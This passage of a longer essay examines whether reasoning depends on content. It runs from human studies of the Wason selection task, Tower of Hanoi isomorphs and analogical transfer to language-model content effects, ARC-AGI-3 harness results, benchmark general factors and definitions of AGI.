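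Ragni and Johnson-Laird conceded in their reply that their algorithm might need correction. Kellen and Klauer then answered that much of the reply rested on conceptual and methodological confusions, according to the abstract listed in ScienceGate's *wason selection task*.

The elimination was also less complete than the count suggests. Optimal data selection failed partly because its later version treats the four choices as independent, but Oaksford told Ragni and colleagues that this assumption was a convenience for measuring fit and not central to the theory. The third prediction is better supported, and Kellen and Klauer did not challenge it. Drawing attention to counterexamples makes people more likely to choose correctly, even when the rule is not about cheating or permission.

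### Which explanations save human generality

Stenning and van Lambalgen's explanation comes closest to supporting the claim that human reasoning doesn't depend on content. If the two versions ask different questions, people can answer them differently without being inconsistent on equivalent problems. But this only explains the difference between the card and drinking versions. When Cosmides and colleagues replaced "going out" with "staying home", fewer people solved the problem, even though the task and the kind of rule were the same.

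Oaksford and Chater offer a broader defence. If people always choose the card that best serves their goal, given what they believe about the world, their method is general even though its results vary with the subject. But this defence requires that people misunderstand which cards the rule is about, or bring in assumptions about rarity that don't fit. The failure is then in understanding the problem rather than in reasoning about it. Under relevance theory, the failure is also one of understanding. Comprehension is domain-general, since people use it on every subject, but it leads them to the right cards in some stories and not others.

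Ragni and colleagues argue that people fail in the step from intuition to deliberation: they can look for counterexamples but often don't think to do so. Their reasoning still depends on content if the subject matter determines whether they think of it. Matching bias offers no support for human generality, because someone who picks the cards named in the rule has not reasoned about the rule, and some other process must explain why people succeed in the bar version.

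An experiment could decide between these explanations by giving each person many problems and varying the rule and the question separately. Half the rules would be descriptive and half deontic. For each kind, people would sometimes judge whether everyone or everything on the cards fits the rule, and sometimes list every card that could reveal a violation. The experimenter would tell people that the rule covers only the four cards and that they must make all their choices in advance. The experimenter would also state how common each kind of card is and describe a counterexample equally vividly in every version.

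If the gap between descriptive and deontic rules disappeared when people were asked the same question about both, the card and bar versions would be different problems and the argument would lose its main example. If people switched from the q card to the not-q card on learning that q was common, Oaksford and Chater's explanation would gain support. If the gap closed only when the counterexample was equally vivid in both versions, people would be able to solve both but would need the story to prompt them. If the gap remained under all these controls, it would be much stronger evidence that human reasoning depends on content than the original pair is.

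## Whether people can carry a solution from one problem to its equivalent

Psychologists disagree about whether the card and bar versions are the same problem, but other sets of problems are indisputably isomorphic. Experiments with these and similar problems also test more than people's first attempts. Someone who fails a puzzle may still solve it with practice, or after seeing the solution to an equivalent one. Psychologists call it "transfer" when someone applies the solution of one problem to another. If people could not do this, they would have to learn every subject from scratch, and human learning would be much narrower than Yudkowsky and Hassabis suppose.

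### The Tower of Hanoi in disguise

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, in most of these experiments, three disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time to get from one arrangement to another. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and it cannot go on top of a smaller disk.

In the 1970s John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the puzzle as stories about three monsters and three globes, each small, medium or large. The aim is for every monster to have a globe of its own size. In one story the monsters pass globes to one another, and in the other they keep their globes and change the globes' sizes. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules, which match those of the original puzzle.

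| Tower of Hanoi | Passing globes | Changing globes |
|---|---|---|
| A peg | A monster | A size of globe |
| A disk | A globe | A monster |
| A smaller disk | A larger globe | A larger monster |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | A monster with more than one globe can pass only the largest | If globes have the same size, only the largest monster's can change |
| A disk cannot go to a peg with a smaller disk on it | A globe cannot go to a monster with a larger globe | A globe cannot change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

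To move the middle disk to the peg that holds the smallest disk, the player must first move the smallest disk to the third peg. In the passing story, the medium monster cannot receive the medium globe while it holds the large one, so it must first pass the large globe to the third monster. In the changing story, the medium monster cannot make its globe medium while the large monster's globe is medium, so the large monster must first change its globe to the third size.

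Every arrangement and every move in one version has a counterpart in the others, so the shortest solution is the same length and there are just as many possible wrong moves. Yet the changing story took people about twice as long as the passing story. In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions. The hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with pegs and disks.

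They traced the difference to how hard it is to check whether a move is legal. When people judged single moves flashed in front of them, they were fairly quick to compare two globes held by one monster. They were slower when different monsters held the globes, because they had to remember one size while looking at the other. The story in which globes change size is harder still, since people have to imagine the globe at its new size before they can compare it.

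The wording of the rules adds to the memory load. Kotovsky and Kushmerick estimated, mainly by counting clauses, that the last two rules in the table initially take up three and four units of memory in the passing story, and four and five in the changing story. Their computer model of a solver could hold only about five units at once, which left little room for comparing globes while remembering a rule, and none for planning two moves ahead.

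People spent most of their time moving slowly and often illegally, and at the end of this phase they were as far from the goal as when they started. Then they moved quickly to the solution in the last minute or so. The first phase was longer in the harder versions, but the second was almost identical in all of them. Kotovsky and Kushmerick explain this by proposing that people eventually know the rules so well that remembering them takes little effort, which frees enough memory to plan two moves at a time. They also mention John Anderson's rival account, in which people could plan earlier but don't because it takes too much effort.

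On either account, the disguise slows people down, but they can still solve the puzzle. The puzzle's physical form also affects how long they take. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move the pieces of the changing version on a screen solved it in half the time of those using pencil and paper.

These times measure how people do on each version separately, not whether someone who has solved one version can use that solution on the next.

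### A general, a doctor and a hint

The best-known experiments on transfer use a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a ray that can destroy a patient's stomach tumour, but a ray strong enough to do this also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through. A weaker ray harms neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that only the tumour receives the full dose.

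In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave some students a story whose solution parallels that of the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. Of the 50 students who tried the tumour problem without a story, 8% found the solution, compared with 76% of the 47 who had the story in front of them and read that it might give them some hints.

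Another of their experiments tested whether students who knew the story would think to use it. Students memorised the story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall. After a short break they got the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint solved it, compared with three of the 15 who were not told this. Two of those three said it had not occurred to them to use the stories, so perhaps only one person made the connection unaided. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 details.

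Students who received the hint still had to work out which story was relevant and what the army stood for. Most of the others presumably could have done the same if they had thought to try. When students memorised only the general's story, 41% solved the problem without a hint and another 35% after one. Bauernschmidt repeated the basic comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made a significant difference.

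Gick and Holyoak acknowledge that the story and the problem are not strictly isomorphic. The mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around their target, and nothing in the tumour problem corresponds to the story's many roads. Such differences make transfer harder. In another story, the general sends his men down the same roads to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. The solution is the same, but the reason for it is quite different, and only 49% of students used it successfully on the tumour even after a hint. However, the mismatch cannot explain the gap between those who got a hint and those who didn't, since both groups had memorised the same story.

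### What helps people notice

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak gave people two parallel stories and asked how they were alike. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water on it at once. Gick and Holyoak expected that comparing the stories would lead people to extract a schema, a general description of the solution that leaves out armies and fires. People who compared two stories solved the tumour problem more often than people with only one relevant story.

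Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, repeated this and then made the conditions less favourable. The first two groups in the table got the tumour problem straight after the stories. The others got it after half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, or a week later in a different room.

| Two parallel stories | People | Solved before a hint | Solved in all |
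|---|---|---|---|
| Compared, no delay | 19 | 47% | 68% |
| Not compared, no delay | 19 | 16% | 74% |
| Compared, 30 minutes' delay | 35 | 11% | 71% |
| Compared, one week's delay | 15 | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories roughly tripled the share of people who solved the problem before the hint but did not raise the total who solved it, so comparing helped people notice the connection but not use it. Half an hour of other work removed this benefit entirely. About 10% of people solve the tumour problem without reading any story, and neither delayed group did better than that before the hint. After the hint, though, 71% of the people who had waited half an hour could solve it. The lower total after a week suggests that people had forgotten some of what they read.

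Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got better transfer after a week and a change of setting. They used three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions that pointed people to the important features, and slightly reworded the tumour problem to emphasise a feature it shared with the stories. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing cases while learning the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer, and add that people often study cases one at a time.

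A delay does much less harm when the two problems look alike. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students read in a laboratory about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass. Without any hint, 81% proposed using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks did not cover the tumour problem. Most of those who failed had not learned the textbook solution.

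A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind when enough of its features match. A second experiment supported this. Superficial features and features essential to the solution both affected whether people thought of the earlier problem, but once someone had pointed out the connection, the essential features mattered more than the superficial ones.

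People therefore seem to search their memories partly by subject matter. This works well when problems about similar things have similar solutions, but badly when equivalent problems are about different things. For example, nothing about D, F, 3 and 7 would remind a person of a bar.

### The same problem in percentages and in counts

Psychologists have also compared how well people solve the same problem in different notations. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives an example that requires Bayesian reasoning, meaning the revision of a probability in light of new evidence. In the example, 0.01% of a population is addicted to heroin. All of the addicts have fresh needle pricks, and so do 0.19% of the people who are not addicted. The task is to find the probability that a person with fresh needle pricks is an addict.

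1. Addicts with needle pricks make up 0.01% × 100% = 0.01% of the population.
2. Other people with needle pricks make up 99.99% × 0.19%, or about 0.19%.
3. The answer is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19) = 5%.

The second version uses natural frequencies, which are counts of people or events. Ten out of 100,000 people are addicts, and all ten have fresh needle pricks. Another 190 of the remaining 99,990 people also have them. Ten of the 200 people with fresh needle pricks are therefore addicts, which is again 5%.

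In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs that Weber and colleagues cite, an average of 4% of people solved problems of this type when the numbers were given as percentages, and 24% did when they were given as natural frequencies. Rates vary considerably between studies. For the 1995 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage that first drew attention to the effect, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* gives 22% for percentages and 48% for natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports that natural frequencies also help with more complicated problems.

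Weber has shown that one can build a mathematical theory of natural frequencies with the same structure as probability theory, so the two notations are equivalent in that sense. But the problems do not require the same steps. In the second version, the multiplication in steps 1 and 2 is already done, so the reader only has to add two numbers and divide. Some of the improvement must come from having less to do, which makes this pair weaker evidence than the Tower of Hanoi about how people treat isomorphic problems. Memory also matters, since according to *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, natural frequencies made no significant difference when people had to perform a demanding memory task at the same time.

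Anyone given the percentages could make the problem easier by imagining 100,000 people and counting. The method works for addiction, cancer screening or any other subject, and it needs only arithmetic that most adults know. The 4% success rate suggests that few people think of it. A similar change helps with a puzzle about Linda, a philosophy graduate with a strong concern for social justice. Most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bruckmaier and colleagues describe research in which people saw this when told to imagine 200 women who fit the description.

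Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of people fail. Weber and colleagues asked students to write down their calculations and found that many had turned the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues blame this partly on school, because German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities and may come to think of them as the only proper method.

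They compare this with Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiment, in which people measured out a volume of water with three jars. A complicated method worked for the first five problems. The next five allowed a much simpler one, but most people kept using the complicated method, and many could not solve the eighth problem, for which only the simple method worked. Luchins's subjects did carry a solution from one problem to others, but they applied it too widely. They recognised that the later problems looked the same and overlooked how they differed.

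### One capacity that needs prompting, or many separate skills

These results could mean that people have a general capacity to apply a solution to any equivalent problem, but need a cue, a teacher or a convenient notation before they use it. They could instead mean that people have many skills, each tied to one subject and rarely applied to others.

The effect of the hint is the best evidence for a general capacity. The hint contained no information about tumours or rays. To use it, students had to match the fortress with the tumour and the soldiers with the rays, and then turn a plan for moving troops into a medical procedure. They could not do this with only a skill for military planning or only a skill for medicine, so some process must work on both subjects. That process is unlikely to be specific to this pair, because the experimenters had made the pair up. The students also needed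 no training in it.

However, the hint reduced the search from everything the students knew to a few stories they had just read. In ordinary life, people are seldom told which of their memories is relevant, and in the experiments with a delay they rarely found it for themselves. The second reading is more accurate on this point. People tend not to apply what they learned in one setting to a new problem unless something in the problem resembles it.

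The two readings are compatible if they describe different stages of thought. People appear to have a fairly general ability to match two problems once they have both in mind, but their ability to recall the right one is much less general. If so, their thinking is not independent of content, because what they recall depends on what the problem is about. They can still learn a wide range of things, especially with help from teachers and textbooks, which supply many of the connections that individuals miss.

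Teaching can also make people less dependent on a prompt. Catrambone and Holyoak cite studies of statistics and algebra in which students who learned abstract rules along with examples often applied the rules to new problems without being prompted. In Catrambone and Holyoak's own experiments, however, all the useful stories illustrated the same solution, in which several weak forces meet at one point. People who succeeded a week later had learned that solution well, but they had not necessarily become better at noticing other parallels.

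A stricter test would train people to compare stories with one kind of solution, then check weeks later whether they noticed parallels between problems with a completely different solution. If they did so more often than untrained people, the training would have improved a general capacity. If they improved only on problems with the original kind of solution, it would have added another local skill.

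The selection task would allow a similar test. Experimenters could let people solve the bar version, explain why the beer drinker and the 16-year-old are the right choices, and then present the letters and numbers, telling half of them that the first puzzle might help with the second. If that half did nearly as well as they had in the bar and the rest did badly, the usual problem would be that people don't notice the connection. If the half given the hint also did badly, most people would be unable to transfer the solution even when told it might help. Cosmides and Tooby's theory could explain that result, because a mechanism that detects cheats might produce the right answer in the bar without giving people a method they could use on other problems.

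## Whether language models show the same dependence on content

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. They have no evolved mechanism for catching cheats. If they also do better on the bar version of the selection task than on the card version, learning alone can produce a content effect, though their training text was written by people who show the effect themselves. Researchers can also give a single model hundreds of problems instead of one or two.

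### Models and people on the same problems

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same logic problems to people and to five language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024, first circulated in 2022). They wrote new problems so that none could have appeared in the models' training data. In their selection tasks, people and models had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

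The human participants did far worse than those in the classic experiments. Their overall score was not significantly above chance, and even the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance only on realistic rules. All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them. The large models generally outscored the human participants, and two of these models beat chance even on arbitrary rules.

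The models also made different mistakes from people. People tended to choose P and Q, or both cards from one half of the rule, such as the D and the F. Models made these errors less often, but more often paired the not-P card with one of the cards for the second half of the rule. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models with published human results on 13 psychological tasks, warns against calling a model human-like just because an effect has the same direction in the model and in people.

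Asking a large model to write out its reasoning before answering sometimes weakened the content effect. Lampinen and colleagues report that a strong model could then reach fairly high accuracy on arbitrary rules and on rules made of nonsense words. Time and education have a similar but limited effect on people. Slower participants did better, but in an earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the version with an arbitrary rule.

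### Duties and cards

The models in that study are now several generations old. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 selection tasks. Half the rules were deontic, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room", and half were descriptive. All nine are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

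An answer counted as correct only if it named both of the right cards and no others. The table shows the models' results without worked examples. The first four models are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% |
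| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% |

Every model did better on deontic rules, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. Worked examples helped most models but did not close the gap. Seals and Shalin (2023) had earlier tested smaller models on social and non-social rules in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*. According to Abe and colleagues, those models also tended to do better on social rules, but by less than would be expected of people.

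These percentages are not directly comparable with human success rates, because three quarters of the rules contain at least one "not". Abe and colleagues also report how often each model chose each card, which allows a rough comparison on the rules without negation, 20 deontic and 20 descriptive. Both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B solved all 20 deontic rules. The card choices imply that gpt-oss-120b solved 11 or 12 of the descriptive rules and Qwen3-32B between 11 and 15. People solve fewer than a quarter of descriptive rules about unfamiliar relations, so these two models did better than people on both kinds of rule, but they still did much better on deontic rules than on descriptive ones.

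Abe and colleagues used the negated rules to test whether models that fail are looking for confirming cases or matching, which means picking the cards the rule mentions. When a deontic rule said that someone *must* do something, the card showing that the person had not done it could reveal a violation, but gpt-oss-20b chose it only 55% of the time. When the rule said *must not*, the card showing that the person had done it could reveal a violation, and the model chose it 95% of the time. Only the second card repeats the words of the rule. The other models' choices on deontic rules also broadly fitted matching rather than a search for confirmation.

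The reasoning models did not follow this pattern on descriptive rules. When the rules contained no negation, gpt-oss-120b never made the usual human mistake of turning the Q card, but it turned the not-P card 40% of the time. The rule does not mention that card, so matching cannot explain why the model turned it.

The wording of the test may explain it. In the usual puzzle, the experimenter says that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print has no such sentence. It gives the rule "If a symbol is a spiral, then the opposite side is a primary color" and lists four cards: spiral, triangle, red and green. If the hidden sides can show anything, the triangle might have a spiral on its back, which would break the rule because a triangle is not a primary colour. Someone who took the instructions literally would therefore turn over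 the spiral, the triangle and the green card, and this answer would be scored as wrong.

If the rule says that the opposite side is *not* a primary colour, a spiral behind the triangle doesn't break it, and the literal answer is the same as the official one. On the 20 descriptive rules of this form, gpt-oss-120b never turned the not-P card and made only one mistake. Ambiguous instructions may therefore explain most of its gap between deontic and descriptive rules. They cannot explain most of the gap for gpt-oss-20b, which left out the card that could reveal a violation 45% of the time on those 20 rules, compared with 5% on the matching deontic rules.

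Other evidence suggests that models do take sentences more literally than people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 25 models with people on conditional statements in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. It attributes the models' inconsistencies to a "Decontextualization Bias", a tendency to rely on the form of the words without fully using the context. A model may therefore fail the card puzzle because it doesn't make the assumptions people usually make, whereas a person can fail it by bringing in too much everyday knowledge.

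The nine models did not include the leading closed models, which only their developers can run directly. The best closed models may no longer show the gap.

### Learned regularities and evolved mechanisms

Cosmides and Tooby explain the human content effect by natural selection, but the models' results might seem to make that explanation unnecessary. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a large model to imitate human language is enough to produce content effects, without any built-in mechanism specific to humans.

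One possible explanation is that models and people adapt to the same facts about the world. Most situations that people meet or write about are familiar and believable. A reasoner that relies partly on what usually happens will be right more often than one that ignores it, but will do worse when a problem is strange or abstract. If this is the cause, a learner could acquire the effect from experience without any special mechanism.

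Another possible explanation for the content effect in language models is that they copy people. The text they learn from contains a great deal of human reasoning, including its mistakes. If people reason well about cheating because of an evolved mechanism, their writing will reflect that, and a model could reproduce the results without having the mechanism. The models' content effect would then depend on the human one and would not be evidence of where the human one came from.

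Present results don't distinguish the two. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training data to see which changes remove the effect. They also want to know whether it appears in models trained on as much language as a person encounters. This matters because models are trained on far more language than any child hears, and a child may not be able to learn in three years what a model can learn from a large part of the internet. The three-year-olds in Harris and Núñez's study could already pick out the picture of a child breaking a rule.

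The newer results are even less relevant to cheater detection, because the deontic rules that Abe and colleagues give as examples are about duties. A guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, and a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. These rules offer nobody a benefit, so there are no cheats to detect. Only about half of the people in the experiments by Cosmides and colleagues solved rules about staying home or taking out the garbage, which also offered no benefit. Three of the nine models solved at least 97.5% of the deontic rules. Sensitivity to cheating can't explain their success, which may come from the word "must" or from the difference between testing a rule and enforcing one.

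Cosmides's variations would be a better test. An experimenter could give models two versions of the law about red volcanic rock, one for people going out and one for people staying home. The experimenter could also give them the switched offers, in which catching a cheat requires choosing the logically wrong cards. If models chose those cards too, they would reproduce the most distinctive part of the human pattern. The experimenter could then train models on text without descriptions of cheating and see whether the pattern remained.

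### Believable conclusions and changed names

Syllogisms allow the same kind of comparison. The argument "All roses need water; some things that need water are red; so some roses are red" is invalid because the red things that need water might all be tulips. Many people accept arguments like this because the conclusion is true. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

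Later work found the effect elsewhere. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Balappanawar and colleagues in which beliefs affected models' use of various rules of propositional logic. A 2026 competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, asked entrants to build systems that judge syllogisms by their form alone. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a description of one entry, gives the scoring formula:

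*score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))*

A system whose answers do not depend on believability has a score equal to its accuracy. A content effect of 1 reduces the score to 59% of the accuracy, and a content effect of 10 to 29%. Under this formula, content-independence is part of reasoning well, much as it is in the first premise of the original argument.

Some researchers have looked inside models for the source of the effect. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), another competition entry, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that models learn reasoning mechanisms that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* describes a similar finding, in which one set of components carries out the inference and others add a bias towards believable conclusions. If this is right, a model that gives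 a wrong answer may still have a general procedure that other processes interfere with, as some psychologists think happens in people.

The UFAL-CUNI system avoids the interference by translating each sentence into a logical formula and then using a separate program, the theorem prover Prover9, to decide whether the conclusion follows. Prover9 receives only the formulas, so it makes no difference whether an argument is about roses or tulips, but mistakes can still enter during translation. Content-independence is not enough for general intelligence in any of the other senses, since Prover9 has it and can do nothing except logic.

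Replacing "Maria has five apples" with "Tom has five apples" in a mathematics problem leaves the problem the same. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, could greatly change models' scores. The original questions and answers may have been in a model's training data. If so, a lower score on the renamed version shows that the original score was too high, as when a student has seen the exam in advance. The drop is still evidence that the model had not mastered the method, because a model that had would not need a memorized answer.

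### The same games with different memories

In September 2026 a model's score on one set of games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the testers changed the software around the model. The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. People can solve all of the games, which come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

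ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's newest model under two harnesses, the programs that pass information between a model and a game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The model can also run at different levels of reasoning effort.

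| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses change what the model can remember but not what the games are about, so this large difference is not a content effect. The closest human parallel is the version of the Tower of Hanoi that people solved faster when they could move the pieces on a screen. To test for dependence on content, experimenters would have to keep the harness the same and redraw each game with different objects and colours.

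OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that memory mattered, based on the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But memory does not explain all the recent progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that under the Standard harness alone, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

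ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and people needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The action count measures experience within the game, one of the quantities in Chollet's formula for intelligence, but not what the model learned before the game started. ARC Prize adds that the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not.

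Astra's result therefore weakens the claim that language models cannot learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. It doesn't show whether their reasoning depends on content, since a model could learn every new game quickly and still do worse on descriptive rules than on deontic ones.

### A general factor across models

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as people do on mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests covering subjects such as mathematics, history and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, against 40% to 50% in people.

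The correlations are stronger partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable. When Ilić and Gignac used only the shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also less varied than a good human intelligence test and included no spatial problems, so they called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence".

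More recent studies have produced similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a share of 79.4% for a set of the most advanced models. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, the correlations were nearly as high between subjects (0.68) as within them (0.79).

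Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers models up to late 2025, estimates that the largest component explains a smaller share of the variation, about half. Models that score high on a second, weaker component are good at agentic tasks, in which they use a computer or other tools over many steps, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". Abilities therefore mostly rise together, but each developer's models have some strengths and weaknesses of their own.

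### How training can produce the factor

Such correlations can appear even if getting better at one thing never helps a model with another. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 20 points on both a law test and a coding test, while the other half are new and average 80 on both. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10. Across the whole sample, they correlate at 0.9 because the new models score much higher on both tests.

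Real samples have this problem to some degree. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, and that general ability rises with training computation. Newer models also tend to be larger and to learn from more text. Since that text covers law, coding and history, a model trained on more of it can improve in all three without relying on any common skill.

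Kearns measured how much of the pattern depends on model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 kinds of task, he found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on different tasks. The average fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that could be predicted from a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training). He argues that earlier studies partly mistook size for ability. However, most of the correlation remained, and 0.48 is about as high as the average for people. Some of the remainder could still come from differences in training, because models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts and kinds of text.

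Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of the factor. On the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so anything that improves that ability raises scores on all of them. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Either would produce roughly the same table of scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

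Psychologists face much the same choice over g, but developers can investigate the cause with experiments, which correlations between finished models cannot replace. For example, they could train two otherwise identical models, give only one of them extra practice at coding, and see whether it also improved at law.

A factor across models is also no better a measure of any one model's breadth than g is of a human mind's. It doesn't necessarily put people on the same scale as models, either. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

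Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with other benchmarks. A high correlation would favour the deep explanation, because developers would not have trained their models for that task. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for the models. The selection task is certainly not unusual, since people have been writing about it for more than half a century.

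## What the argument implies for definitions of AGI

A general factor across models doesn't show that any of them is an artificial general intelligence. Whether one is depends on what the term means, and people have meant different things by it from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book's definition described systems that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones, and did not mention humans.

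Current definitions of AGI mostly compare machines with human minds, with paid workers, or with each other in how well they learn. Human failures on the selection task have different implications for each comparison.

### A well-educated adult as the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten broad abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human test scores. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

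| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Newer models have overtaken both, but these scores show how the method works. Neither model could store new long-term memories, such as the name of someone the user mentioned yesterday. Developers partly make up for this by letting a model reread very long texts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. They recommend publishing all ten scores because the total can also mislead: a system could score 90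 points with no long-term memory and so have a kind of amnesia.

The selection task would come under deduction, which is worth 2 of the 100 points, so a system that failed every test of deduction could still score 98. Most well-educated adults fail the task, so a machine that failed it could still match a well-educated adult, as the definition requires. But a score of 100 requires mastery of everything tested, which Hendrycks and colleagues say describes a highly proficient person, not just anyone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short of AGI by this measure.

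### Which people to compare a machine with

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, which grade systems by how well they perform and how general they are. *Defining AI Agents* says that a system at the lowest level, "emerging", does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scheme allowed only two degrees of generality, "narrow" and "general".

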